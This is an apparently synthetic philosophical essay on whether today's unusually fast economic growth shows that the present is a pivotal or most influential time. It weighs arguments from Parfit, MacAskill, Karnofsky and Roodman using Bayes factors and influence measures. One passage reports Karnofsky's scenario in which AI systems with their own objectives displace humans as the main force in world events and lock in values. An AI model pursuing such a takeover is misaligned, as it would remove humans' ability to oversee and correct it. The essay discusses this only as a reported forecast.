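# Does living in an era of anomalous growth mean living at a pivotal time?

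## The inference from fast growth to a pivotal time

Near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". His reason was that, after two centuries of scientific and technological discoveries, "the world has never changed as fast". He expected people to gain even greater powers soon, including the power to transform themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely over the next few centuries, he thought, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy.

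Parfit made similar remarks elsewhere, though not always for this reason. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) collected them in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* and noted that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for or against it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he gave a different reason, that humans may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only they could start a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and they could still prevent it. This reason doesn't depend on economic growth. In the 2011 passage, Parfit does appeal to the pace of change, which later writers have quantified.

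Many of those writers hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of the case for this view rests on how long the future could be and how many people could live in it. Earth may stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and in one scenario from Our World in Data, an online research publication, 125 quadrillion children would be born in that span. A longtermist therefore has good reason to ask whether people alive now have unusual influence over the future. Roughly, this means asking whether a given amount of money or effort does more expected good now than at other times.

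### Growth rates, past and present

World output is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Growth at a steady percentage rate compounds, so rates are easiest to compare as doubling times, which are about 70 divided by the rate in percent. Output doubles in about 700 years at 0.1 percent annual growth, 35 years at 2 percent, and 20 years at 3.5 percent.

MacAskill puts present world growth at around 3.5 percent a year. In his later book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he writes that growth was close to zero for humanity's first 290,000 years, around 0.1 percent in the agricultural era, and above 2 percent only in the last hundred years. The most recent doubling of the world economy took nineteen years. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) projected slightly slower growth of 3.1 percent for 2026. The fund's October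 forecast was also 3.1 percent, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

The older numbers are rough. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts its series in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Growth from then to 1820, for which Roodman's figure is $741 billion, averages about 0.05 percent a year, and would average only 0.07 percent if the first number were ten times too high. MacAskill raises the harder question of whether anyone can compare wealth across such spans at all. A person who wanted dodo meat above everything else would regard some people in the past as far richer than anyone today. Physical measures have problems too, since the US economy grew by about half over twenty years without using more energy.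 The exact ratio between one era's growth and another's is therefore not very reliable, but the contrast is large enough to remain even if the measurements are considerably off.

The growth era, as used here, is the period since roughly 1800 in which world output has grown by a few percent a year, plus however long such growth continues. MacAskill sets similar boundaries in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, starting the era 250 years ago and ending it whenever growth falls below 1 percent a year. Researchers disagree about whether the growth leading up to today was one long acceleration or a series of separate phases (foraging, farming, industry), each with its own typical rate. On either view, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out, the modern phase is by far the shortest and fastest, so the inference doesn't depend on settling that dispute.

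### Why growth at this rate cannot last

The economist Robin Hanson made the basic argument in 2009. The philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), gave the version that MacAskill's book follows. He assumes growth of 2 percent a year, close to the rate in the most advanced economies, because part of the world's faster growth comes from poor countries catching up with rich ones. After 8,200 years at 2 percent, output would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, and the galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

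MacAskill does the same calculation for 10,000 years and gets 10¹⁹ present-day economies per atom. This is surprisingly far above "several", given that both writers use the same growth rate.

| | Karnofsky | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Years of growth at 2 percent | 8,200 | 10,000 |
| Output as a multiple of today's | 3 × 10⁷⁰ | 10⁸⁶ |
| Atoms available | under 10⁷⁰ | about 10⁶⁷ |
| Today's economies per atom | several | 10¹⁹ |

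Most of the gap comes from the extra 1,800 years, which multiply output by about 3 × 10¹⁵. The rest comes from the number of atoms. MacAskill writes "in the galaxy", but his result implies about 10⁶⁷ atoms, which is roughly the number within ten thousand light years of Earth, as far as anyone could travel in the time. Karnofsky counts the whole Milky Way. The choice makes little difference, because a thousandfold error in the number of atoms moves the date by only about 350 years. A calculation based on energy gives a nearer limit. Karnofsky reports that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

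One objection is that economic value could keep growing without more matter, because people might come to value what they make from the same atoms more and more. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, grants that this is conceivable but argues that it would require extreme increases in value. Suppose the best single second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years, and would then have to continue. (Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds a little over a century.) He argues that a trend only a couple of hundred years old gives little reason to expect ten thousand more years of the same, and that beings who understood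 value well enough to create so much of it would probably reach the limits quickly instead of approaching them at a steady 2 percent. He doesn't claim to prove that such long growth is impossible, but his weaker claim seems right and is enough to support the inference.

The calculation puts an upper limit on how long the growth era can last but doesn't show how it will end. Karnofsky names stagnation, collapse and explosion as possibilities. In an explosion, the economy would reach its maximum size much sooner, within about 250 years if it doubled every year and within 20 if it doubled every month.

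### From unstable growth to leverage

Careful writers have gone from these facts to claims about influence, sometimes within a sentence or two. Roodman is a good example because he explains the instability so explicitly. In his model, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, since a larger economy can pay for more research and a new idea can raise output everywhere at once. He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Suppose that over a generation investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

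When Roodman fitted a simpler model with the same tendency to the record since 10,000 BCE, output went to infinity around 2047. He reads the infinity as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable and might spike, plunge or do some of both, rather than as a literal forecast. There is precedent for this caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Roodman's model also overpredicts growth since 1990.

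He concludes from this that the range of possible futures is wide, and that citizens and funders should try to improve the odds "at this moment of potential leverage". The word "potential" is a fair hedge, but a wide range of outcomes does not imply that people can choose among them. People watching a die roll, for example, cannot affect which of its six faces comes up.

Karnofsky calls the present "unusual and unstable" and infers that this is "a quite remarkable century, with some chance of being the most remarkable". At that point he has shown only that this century will probably rank among the eighty or so fastest-growing ever, could turn out to be the fastest, and could be humanity's last. The essay belongs to a series arguing that this may be the most important century, and he says his detailed reasoning about AI comes in later instalments. He also wants more people to think about whether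 our actions could change which future happens, which is the right question, but we can't answer it from growth figures alone.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that few people who ever live will have as much power to influence the future for the better as people do now, and he cites rapid technological, social and environmental change as a reason. But in his earlier chapter he argues against what he calls the hinge of history claim, that people alive now are among the very most influential who will ever live. He reconciles the two in the book's notes, where he says that the chapter's arguments count against this being the most influential time ever, but that he thinks the case for it being an enormously influential time is very strong. Even in the chapter, he calls fast economic and technological progress the strongest argument for thinking the present is unusually influential.

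The inference also appears in economics. Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, describes the expansion of the last 0.08 percent of human history as anomalous and, citing the possible loss of trillions of future lives, suggests that the current generation may live in the most consequential era. He then argues that societal collapse is inevitable and that people should manage it to limit the harm. If he is right, people cannot prevent collapse, so what makes the era consequential must be how they manage it and what they build afterwards.

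### The inference in numbered form

Written out in full, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The present rate of growth is rare. It is far above the rate in almost all of the past, and it cannot last for more than some thousands of years.
2. Growth this fast means rapid change in technology and society.
3. Rapid change leaves matters of lasting importance open, so that they could go one way or another.
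4. People alive now can tell how to affect those matters for the better.
5. So present actions have unusual influence over the long-run future.

The first two premises are empirical, and writers usually state and defend them. The case for premise 1 is strong, but the growth era is a small part of the future only if the future is long. A growth era of ten thousand years would be a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future. If humanity died out in 2200, however, fast growth might fill most of the time it had left.

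Premise 2 holds only loosely, because world output also rises when poor countries adopt techniques that rich ones have used for decades. Growth of 3 percent a year therefore overstates how fast the technological frontier is moving. As evidence that discovery has sped up, Karnofsky cites Isaac Asimov's chronology of science, which begins in 4 million BC and gives 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. He concedes that such books may favour the recent past. The year 1500 also falls about three centuries before the growth era, which fits poorly with a tight link between growth and discovery. But nobody in this debate seriously doubts that technology now changes much faster than it did for most of history.

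Premises 3 and 4 usually go unstated, and they are much harder to check. Premise 3 is a claim about what would have happened had people acted otherwise, which data on economic output don't record. It also combines two ideas, that a matter is open today and that the decision made now will last. The first can be true without the second, because a later generation can reopen the matter. The usual explanation for how a decision could last is lock-in, in which a set of values or a ruling group becomes stable for a very long time. Premise 4 concerns knowledge. When Parfit writes "if we act wisely", he assumes that people can find out which actions are wise, and fast change might make that harder.

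The conclusion that present influence is unusual also requires people at most other times to have less of it. But premise 1 identifies an era that could last thousands of years, and the people now alive will see only a few decades of it.

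## What "pivotal" can mean

The numbered argument begins with how fast the world is changing and ends with how much good a person can do. Writers often cover the distance between the two with a single word, and call the present important, critical or decisive. At least four properties of a time can lie behind such a word:

- change, when much in the world is different at the end of a period from what it was at the beginning
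- stakes, when what happens in the period matters greatly for how things go afterwards
- openness, when more than one outcome is still possible
- influence, when someone alive at the time can knowingly make the outcome better.

In this report, a pivotal time combines high stakes with openness. It need not be a time of fast change, and the people alive then may have no influence over it. Parfit's remarks about the hinge of history draw on high stakes, openness, fast change and influence without separating them.

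### Why change, stakes and openness are not enough

An economy could double every twenty years along a course that nobody could alter, so rapid growth alone doesn't show that people can influence where it leads. Visible upheaval isn't a reliable sign of influence either. *Hinges and crises*, a forum post prompted by the COVID pandemic, suggests that some of the periods with the most influence will look like crises to the people in them. That seems plausible, but quiet periods could also matter a great deal, and some crises might not.

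High stakes don't give people influence either. On what MacAskill calls the Time of Perils view, humanity is passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk. He points out that this would be of merely historical interest if nobody could reduce the risk. People in 1600, for example, lived with the risk of a major asteroid collision, which MacAskill puts at about one in a hundred million per year if nobody intervenes. Whether an asteroid struck mattered enormously to the future, but they didn't know about the danger and couldn't have done anything about it if they had.

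The asteroid case is also open in a sense, since for all anyone in 1600 could tell, a collision might or might not happen. But it lacks contingency, which requires that the outcome depend on what people do. Even an outcome that does depend on people may be out of any one person's control. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and small events such as a dog running into the road may decide which side that is. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, answer that politics usually works differently. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard across much of Europe. So accident can settle the same question in one place and a ruler's decision can settle it in another. The choice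 of which side to drive on also shows that an outcome can be open and persistent with very little at stake.

Change, stakes and openness together are not enough for influence, because the person who could make the difference may not know that they can.

### Influence belongs to a person as well as a time

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. The idea comes from Philip Trammell's model of when philanthropists should give. In the model, the good someone does depends on how much they spend, how quickly further spending becomes less effective, and a scale factor for the opportunities of the time. By influence, MacAskill means this scale factor, so a time is not more influential just because philanthropists have more money.

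The measure also concerns how much one altruist can do, not how much happens in total. In a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill compared the seventeenth and twentieth centuries. The twentieth may have mattered more overall, but only about a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth, so a single altruist might have had more effect then.

Two people living at the same time can differ just as much in influence, and an average over a whole century can hide such differences. MacAskill mentions a farmer in the rural Central African Republic. Even if the present is the most influential time in history, the farmer has no access to the opportunities that make it so. MacAskill therefore proposes assigning influence to "person-times", meaning a particular person at a particular time.

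MacAskill also imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and chose not to use a chance to discourage him from entering politics. This person changed nothing but still counts as highly influential, because influence depends on what a person is able to do. In another case, a hunter-gatherer had an opportunity to shape the whole future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. MacAskill says the hunter-gatherer lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one, since he couldn't have turned resources into large amounts of expected value.

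Without foreknowledge, which nobody really had, the man in 1910 is in the same position as the hunter-gatherer. He may know a young man whose career will lead to millions of deaths, but he has no reason to treat the young man differently from anyone else.

"Expected good" also depends on whose probabilities we use, and MacAskill says we should use our own. He asks readers to imagine passing resources to someone else. Suppose we have a 60 percent chance of using them well and she has an 80 percent chance, and success is worth 1 unit and failure nothing. She produces 0.8 units in expectation to our 0.6, so we should hand the resources over, even if up to 0.2 units are lost in doing so. Better options can justify the transfer just as better knowledge can. If our best option is worth 1 unit, and hers is equally likely to be worth 2 or a half, her expected value is 1.25 and we should again hand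 them over. If her chance of the better option were only 10 percent, her expected value would be 0.65 and we should keep them.

This rule about probabilities seems to overturn the verdict on the hunter-gatherer. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, observes that ignorance reduces how much a person knows about the good they can do, not how much good they can do. We know from the story that one of the hunter-gatherer's options would transform the future. By our probabilities, then, he can do an immense amount of expected good, and MacAskill should call him influential. Moral error raises a similar problem, because someone with mistaken values still has the best option, even though they are less likely to choose it.

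Mogensen offers a repair, which he credits to a referee and to Ben Eggleston. It assumes that the person tries to do as much good as possible by direct spending. The person's own factual and moral beliefs determine which action they would choose, and we then judge by our beliefs how much good that action would do. The hunter-gatherer would perhaps share his food, which is kind but wouldn't transform the future. The man in 1910 would talk to Hitler. The repaired definition gives the verdict MacAskill intended in both cases, and it seems the best one available. It makes both foresight and sound values part of influence.

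Mogensen finds the line between spending and investing unclear, which matters for one of the hard cases below. Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, assessed six definitions of a hinge of history and added one of their own. They asked whether each definition put human agency at the centre, helped with decisions and had implications for the use of resources. None fully met all three criteria.

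### Significance, persistence and contingency

Openness and stakes are rough notions, and there is a more exact way to express how much an event matters. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, start with some feature of the world, such as an institution or the survival of civilisation, and an event that affects how long the feature lasts. Let T be how long it lasts if the event happens, ΔT the part of that time due to the event, and ΔV the value that the event adds. They then define three quantities:

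- significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value of each unit of added time
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T, the share of the feature's duration that is due to the event.

Multiplying them gives the value of the event:

ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency

In their example, the feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event it exists only in the middle two periods, and with the event it exists in all four. Persistence is therefore 4, and contingency is 1/2 because half of that duration is due to the event. Significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and 8 units from the two added periods. The product is 4.5 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, the same as adding 1 and 8 directly.

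The formula is true by definition, but it is useful because each factor can be enormous or close to zero, and if any factor is zero, so is the product. Passing a law that lasts a thousand years adds nothing if another government would have passed the same law the same day. Great change can therefore happen even when no particular decision has any value.

These definitions work best for events that make something last longer. If an event improves a thing without extending its life, as when a religion that would have arisen anyway takes a less cruel form, ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues offer a second version for these cases, in which significance is the feature's average value over its whole duration and contingency is the share of its total value due to the event. In the example these are 15/4 and 9/15, and the product of significance, persistence and contingency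 is again 9.

Neither version has a separate term for what the person causing the event could know. Suppose someone must choose between the event worth 9 units and another that destroys 9, and might mistake one for the other. If p is her chance of choosing correctly, the expected value of her choice is 9p − 9(1 − p), or 9(2p − 1). This is zero when p is 50 percent, 1.8 at 60 percent and 5.4 at 80 percent. Below 50 percent it is negative, so giving her more power makes the expected outcome worse. Raising p from 60 to 80 percent triples the expected value without changing the significance, persistence or contingency of the good event.

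MacAskill and colleagues have a version of the equation for uncertainty, which replaces value and duration with their expected values. Applying it to the event of giving this person resources would account for her mistakes. But a low result could mean either that the future was fixed or that she was ignorant, and these call for different remedies. It seems clearer to use their formula to value an event she could bring about, multiply by the probability that she chooses it, and divide by the resources it requires, which gives something close to influence.

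### Critical periods in which nothing changes

Political scientists use a related notion, the critical juncture, to explain why established institutions can be so hard to change. Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect some outcome. "Short" is relative to the process that the choices set going. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome the following year. "More likely" is relative to the times before and after, so the definition implies that the opportunity ends.

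They insist that a critical juncture need not produce change. A period was still critical if an institution could have gone several ways but ended up where it started. Scholars who look only at cases of change miss such periods and can draw the wrong conclusions about causes. In earlier work on European democracies between the world wars, Capoccia compared crises that democracy survived with crises that destroyed it. The comparison gave a clearer picture of which decisions had mattered than a study of the failures alone could have.

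On Capoccia and Kelemen's account, a juncture has to be critical for something in particular. A country's party system may be open to reshaping while its form of government is not, and institutions often come through great upheavals unaltered. Calling the growth era critical is therefore not very informative unless the outcome is named. Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish critical junctures from tipping points, where a cause builds up over a long time until it passes a threshold and brings sudden change. The result becomes steadily more likely during the buildup, so there may be no short period in which choices matter unusually much. If economic growth feeds on itself until it explodes, as in Roodman's model, the explosion could be a tipping point. People near the threshold might still be able to prevent it, but the speed of the change would not be evidence that they could.

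A near miss is the opposite case, in which a great deal is open and nothing changes. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced at night to charge its batteries. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute, American ships and planes surrounded it with searchlights and warning fire. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down from the conning tower. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The submarine slipped away the next day.

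The evidence for these details is imperfect. They come largely from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi 2002) contains a somewhat different account from Vadim Orlov, who was aboard B-59. In Orlov's account, Savitsky masters his anger and consults Arkhipov and a political officer before deciding to surface. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident in 1997 without describing his own part in it, but he did say that the captain could have dived on instinct, believing he was under attack.

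Nobody knows whether a nuclear torpedo would have led to a wider nuclear war, but the chance can hardly have been negligible on the most dangerous day of the crisis. According to Ketov, the outcome depended partly on the luck of an obstructed stairway and partly on Arkhipov, who could see what was going on and had the standing to interrupt the captain. For a few minutes he may have had more influence than almost anyone in history. The American crews could also have reduced the danger by holding their fire, but they didn't know how near Savitsky had come to using the torpedo, so they were closer to the hunter-gatherer's position. A rich philanthropist in New York that night could have done nothing for B-59, however much money they were willing to spend.

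### Karnofsky's two senses of "most important century"

In an appendix to Cold Takes' *“Most Important Century” Series*, Karnofsky gives the phrase two meanings. The first is that this century could be the most important for humanity, because humans as we know them may give way to computer simulations of people, or to AI systems with their own objectives, as the main force in world events. The second is that it could be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because whatever takes over may build stable civilisations whose values stay fixed for billions of years. If people develop AI this century that can automate scientific and technological progress, he gives the first at least a 50 percent chance and the second at least 25 percent.

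The human sense of "pivotal" requires change by definition. It also requires high stakes and openness, since Karnofsky describes the century as humans' best opportunity to influence what comes after them. But he also says that some past century may have been the most important one for chimpanzees, perhaps one in which humans were beginning to emerge. No chimpanzee could have recognised that or acted on it, so if he is right, importance of this kind doesn't require foresight or influence.

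The galactic sense depends above all on stakes and persistence. Change matters as the way civilisation reaches the point of lock-in, after which there might be very little change at all. Whether openness is also necessary depends on how one reads him. He writes that enough locking-in this century could make it the most important of all time. Taken literally, this could be true even if the same values would have prevailed whatever people did. Elsewhere in the series he considers three kinds of future: one in which governments fix their societies' properties, one that military competition shapes in predictable ways, and one that stays truly dynamic. He argues that if events this century determine which of these we get, it could be the most important century even if we get the dynamic future and great events follow. This more interesting version does require openness.

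Karnofsky also believes that people have influence, writing that things could go "a lot of different ways" and that people have a chance to affect which. This claim goes beyond both definitions. He also finds it very unclear whether the future he describes would be good or bad, and warns readers against rushing to do something. He recommends actions that look helpful on several conflicting views, which is sensible advice for people who may be living at a pivotal time with limited foresight.

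### Four hard cases

Fast growth on a fixed path is the easiest case to judge. Suppose output grows enormously and what people build lasts for millions of years, but the same things would have happened whatever anyone did. Significance and persistence are high, and contingency is zero. The period might deserve the longest chapter in a history of the world, but an altruist who wanted to improve the far future would have no reason to prefer living in it.

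The founding of a world religion in a slow-changing age is a harder case. In the agricultural era, most people's working lives differed little from their grandparents'. Yet a few teachers and their followers shaped the values of billions of people. MacAskill argues that Europeans in 1600 had poor opportunities to affect the long run, but he allows that shaping values through religious institutions may be an exception. A founder knows what he is teaching and hopes it will spread, but he can't predict what his followers will do with it fifteen centuries later, and he may be wrong about what is good.

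The distinction between spending and investing is a problem here too. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, which his measure of influence leaves out, but he seems to treat other lasting changes in values as direct effects. Mogensen asks why anyone would draw the line there. A preacher who wins converts to universal charity would be investing, while one who persuades a king to abolish torture would be spending, though both might do the same amount of lasting good. The founders of religions seem to have lived at pivotal times, and some may have had great influence, but the definition doesn't give a firm answer.

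In the B-59 case, very few people had influence, and they had it although not much changed. The hunter-gatherer perhaps had as great an opportunity as anyone, but no influence. In the table, "much changes" refers to the period each case covers, which for B-59 is a single night.

| Case | Much changes | Much is at stake | The outcome is open | Someone can knowingly improve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
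| Fast growth on a fixed path | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A world religion begins in a slow age | Little | Yes | Probably | Perhaps a few people |
| Submarine B-59, October 1962 | No | Yes | Yes | Arkhipov, on Ketov's account |
| The hunter-gatherer's unknown opportunity | No | Yes | Yes | No |

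## How much a rare growth rate should change our minds

If humanity lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable, the growth era will take up a tiny part of history. But a rare feature of a period, such as fast growth, is evidence of the period's influence only if influential times are more likely than other times to have that feature. Rarity alone is not enough, because every period is rare in some respect. For example, only one century is the twenty-first, but that is no reason to think people alive now have unusual influence over the future.

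The Bayes factor measures how strong such evidence is. It is how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

Bayes factor = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

To update the odds that ours is the most influential century, we multiply them by the Bayes factor of the evidence. Suppose one century in 100,000 has fast growth. If the most influential century also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of having fast growth, the Bayes factor would be 1, and our growth rate would be no evidence. If that chance were 10 percent, the Bayes factor would be about 10,000, and if it were 100 percent, about 100,000. The rarity of fast growth therefore limits how strong the evidence can be, but its actual strength depends on how closely growth and influence are linked.

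### A million people out of a trillion trillion

MacAskill thinks the hinge of history claim should start with an extremely low prior, meaning the probability someone gives it before considering the evidence. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which people should set their priors as if they were random members of the whole population. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot's prior probability of being among its hundred funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

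To apply this to influence, he asks how likely we are to be among the million most influential people who will ever live. If a billion people live in each century for the next billion years, 10,000 trillion people are still to come on Earth alone. If humanity also settled 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with the same number of people at each star, the total would be about a trillion trillion. The prior would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people were still to come, the prior would be one in a hundred million.

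Raising the probability of the hinge claim from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance (a p-value of 0.05) has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The main arguments for the claim concern extinction risk and the lock-in of values through technologies such as advanced AI. MacAskill describes these as informal arguments about the future that aren't based on data or well-understood mechanisms. He doubts that they deserve much more weight than one good trial.

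(A footnote in his chapter defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the claim given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That is the odds after updating, which in his example would be 1 to 9, not ten million. His calculation uses the correct definition, so the slip does no harm.)

### Why the claim is fishy as well as improbable

People often rightly believe things that had a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet someone who deals out a jumbled sequence has no reason to doubt what they see. If the cards came out sorted by suit and rank, they would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. Shuffling is as likely to produce the sorted order as the jumbled one, but the sorted order has a rival explanation. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that someone had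 arranged the pack that way, this would be about 10⁶² times likelier than getting the order by shuffling.

MacAskill calls a claim like this "fishy", and thinks the hinge claim is fishy too. Here the rival explanation is bad reasoning. People notice the events of their own time more than past or future ones, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to believe that the risk is high. His example of the first bias is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (Li Si had a point, since Qin did unify China, although the dynasty then fell within about fifteen years.)

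*Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post that preceded the chapter, quantifies this. If we did live at the most influential time, we would almost certainly have evidence that seemed to show it. MacAskill guesses that if we didn't, the chance of having such evidence would still be about 1 percent, because at least one of the last hundred centuries must have looked equally momentous to the people in it. The Bayes factor is therefore about 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. He calls the 1 percent conservative, and his own examples suggest a higher figure, since they include the beginnings of several world religions, the Reformation, the colonial period, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars. If eight of the hundred centuries qualified, the Bayes factor would be about 12 and the updated probability about 1 in 8,000.

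This argument treats the evidence as only an impression of living at an important time, but the evidence about growth is more specific. Li Si may have had that impression, but he couldn't have pointed to a measured growth rate that cannot last ten thousand years. Nobody in a slow-growing century could mistakenly think they had such evidence, so the growth rate itself isn't fishy. If anything is fishy, it is the step from growth to influence, where people have to rely on judgement that the biases MacAskill describes could distort.

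MacAskill has since become less suspicious of such judgement. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he called his earlier argument an "outside view", which means expecting broad trends to continue and doubting that any moment is special. Since 2017 he had informally compared this approach with reasoning from the particular mechanisms at work, and he thought people who reasoned from mechanisms had done better on COVID, solar power and AI progress. This is a reason to trust their forecasts of technology more. But those forecasts could be checked within a few years, and no comparable record exists for judgements about which century will matter most over a billion years.

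### The 10 percent concession

After arguing for a tiny prior, MacAskill concedes a lot to the argument from growth. He says that even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should put at least a 10 percent chance on our time being among the most influential 10,000 years. His reason is that fast growth can't last much longer than that, so we already live in the period of unusually high growth.

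Suppose history will contain 10 million centuries, of which 100 belong to the growth era and exactly one is the most influential. Before we know anything about growth, the probability that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10 million. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential century is in the growth era.

- If ours is the most influential century, the chance that it has fast growth is 0.1.
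- If ours is not, the chance that it has fast growth is about 100 in 10 million, or 0.00001.
- The Bayes factor is 0.1 / 0.00001, or about 10,000.
- The probability that ours is the most influential century rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000.

We can check this by dividing the 10 percent equally among the 100 centuries, which gives each 0.1 percent. So even with evidence a hundred times stronger than the conventional threshold for "decisive", the odds against the claim are still 999 to 1. This 0.1 percent matches the low end of MacAskill's own estimate in the 2019 post, where he put the probability that this is the most influential century between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he called that range made-up and unstable.

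Spreading probability evenly over all 10 million centuries would give the growth era only 0.001 percent. Anyone who accepts the 10 percent therefore already believes that an average century of fast growth is about 10,000 times likelier than an average slow one to be the most influential. That belief has to rest on an argument about how growth affects influence, since no data on output could show it, and such arguments are informal too.

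Greg Lewis, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, pressed MacAskill on a similar point. Moving from a prior of one in a hundred million to a final probability of about 0.1 percent requires a Bayes factor of around 100,000, yet MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about particular dangers can supply a factor of even 100. MacAskill replied that most of the update comes instead from the facts that we live early in history, on a single planet and in a time of fast growth. Lewis answered that if such facts can supply a factor of 100,000, it is hard to see why arguments about a particular danger couldn't supply the rest. This seems right. Those arguments may still be weak, but their informality is not enough to rule them out.

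Other periods are also candidates for the 10 percent. MacAskill's 2019 post lists a dozen times that might be especially influential, from the hunter-gatherer era to the settlement of other galaxies. If the growth era deserves 10 percent merely for being a plausible candidate, so do the others, but eleven periods that don't overlap can't each have 10 percent, because the total would exceed 100. The growth era still compares fairly well with the other candidates, since the list also includes the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the Cold War, all of which fall within it.

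There may also be more than one growth era. The limits on growth rule out a single very long run at 2 percent a year, but not several runs separated by collapses, and MacAskill thinks civilisation would very probably recover from a collapse. If there were five growth eras of equal length and promise, each would get a probability of 2 percent, and this century would get 0.02 percent.

### Shortening the growth era

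The hundred centuries in the example are close to the longest that growth could last. If growth stops sooner and the 10 percent stays the same, the present century has a larger share of that 10 percent.

| Length of the growth era | Bayes factor | Probability that this century is the most influential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 centuries | about 10,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 10 centuries | about 100,000 | 1 percent |
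| 3 centuries | about 340,000 | 3.3 percent |

Whether we can keep the 10 percent chance that the era contains the most influential century depends on why the era has become shorter. Suppose first that growth will last 100 centuries, but we look only at the ten fastest. If we gave 10 percent to all hundred, we can't also give 10 percent to those ten unless we are certain that the most influential century isn't among the other ninety. If we have no reason to favour the fastest centuries, the ten get 1 percent between them and each stays at 0.1 percent. Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* narrows the era in a similar way when it appeals to growth to show that we live in "a special century, not just a special era". This narrowing needs its own argument for singling out the present.

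Suppose instead that growth stops in 2100, so that the era lasts only three centuries. The present century's probability then depends on why we gave the era 10 percent. One possible reason is that each century of fast growth has some chance of producing a decisive technology. Three centuries offer 3 percent as many chances as a hundred, so the era's share should fall from 10 percent to 0.3 percent, and the present century again stays at 0.1 percent. Another possible reason is that the decisive event is whatever ends the era, such as a collapse or the lock-in of some group's values. That event happens once, however short the era is, so the era can keep its full 10 percent and the present century rises to 3.3 percent. Two people who agree on the 10 percent and the growth figures could therefore still differ by a factor of about thirty on the present century.

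### Karnofsky's burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky reaches 1 in 1,000 by a different calculation. He gives a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in one of his two senses, and asks how strong his arguments must be to support that estimate. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

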